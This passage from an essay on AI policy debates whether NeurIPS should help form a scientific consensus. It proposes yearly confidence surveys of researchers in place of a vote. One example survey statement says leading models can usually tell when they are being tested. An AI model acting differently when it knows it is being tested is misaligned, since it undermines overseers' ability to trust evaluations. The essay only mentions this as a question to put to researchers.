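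A more unusual suggestion is that AI researchers organise the process themselves. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who helped to write the 2026 edition, argued in a 2025 position paper that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, should lead efforts to form a scientific consensus on AI policy. He pointed out, correctly, that the existing reports summarise evidence but nobody has the job of establishing what researchers agree on. NeurIPS already brings thousands of researchers together every year and has a system of peer review, and it could begin without a treaty or a UN vote.

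A vote at a conference, however, would be a poor substitute for the other bodies. The researchers who attend know how models learn and fail, but few are experts on labour markets, war or the law. Many work for the companies whose products they would assess. Surveys of these researchers about extinction have had low response rates and shown wide disagreement, and a vote would not fix either problem. Governments would have no more reason to accept the result than they have to accept the present reports.

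NeurIPS could take a smaller and more useful step by asking a random sample of researchers each year how confident they are in the same twenty or thirty technical statements, such as "Leading models can usually tell when someone is testing them." Bengio's team and the UN panel could then give a number instead of writing "some experts", and anyone could check later whether the experts had been right.
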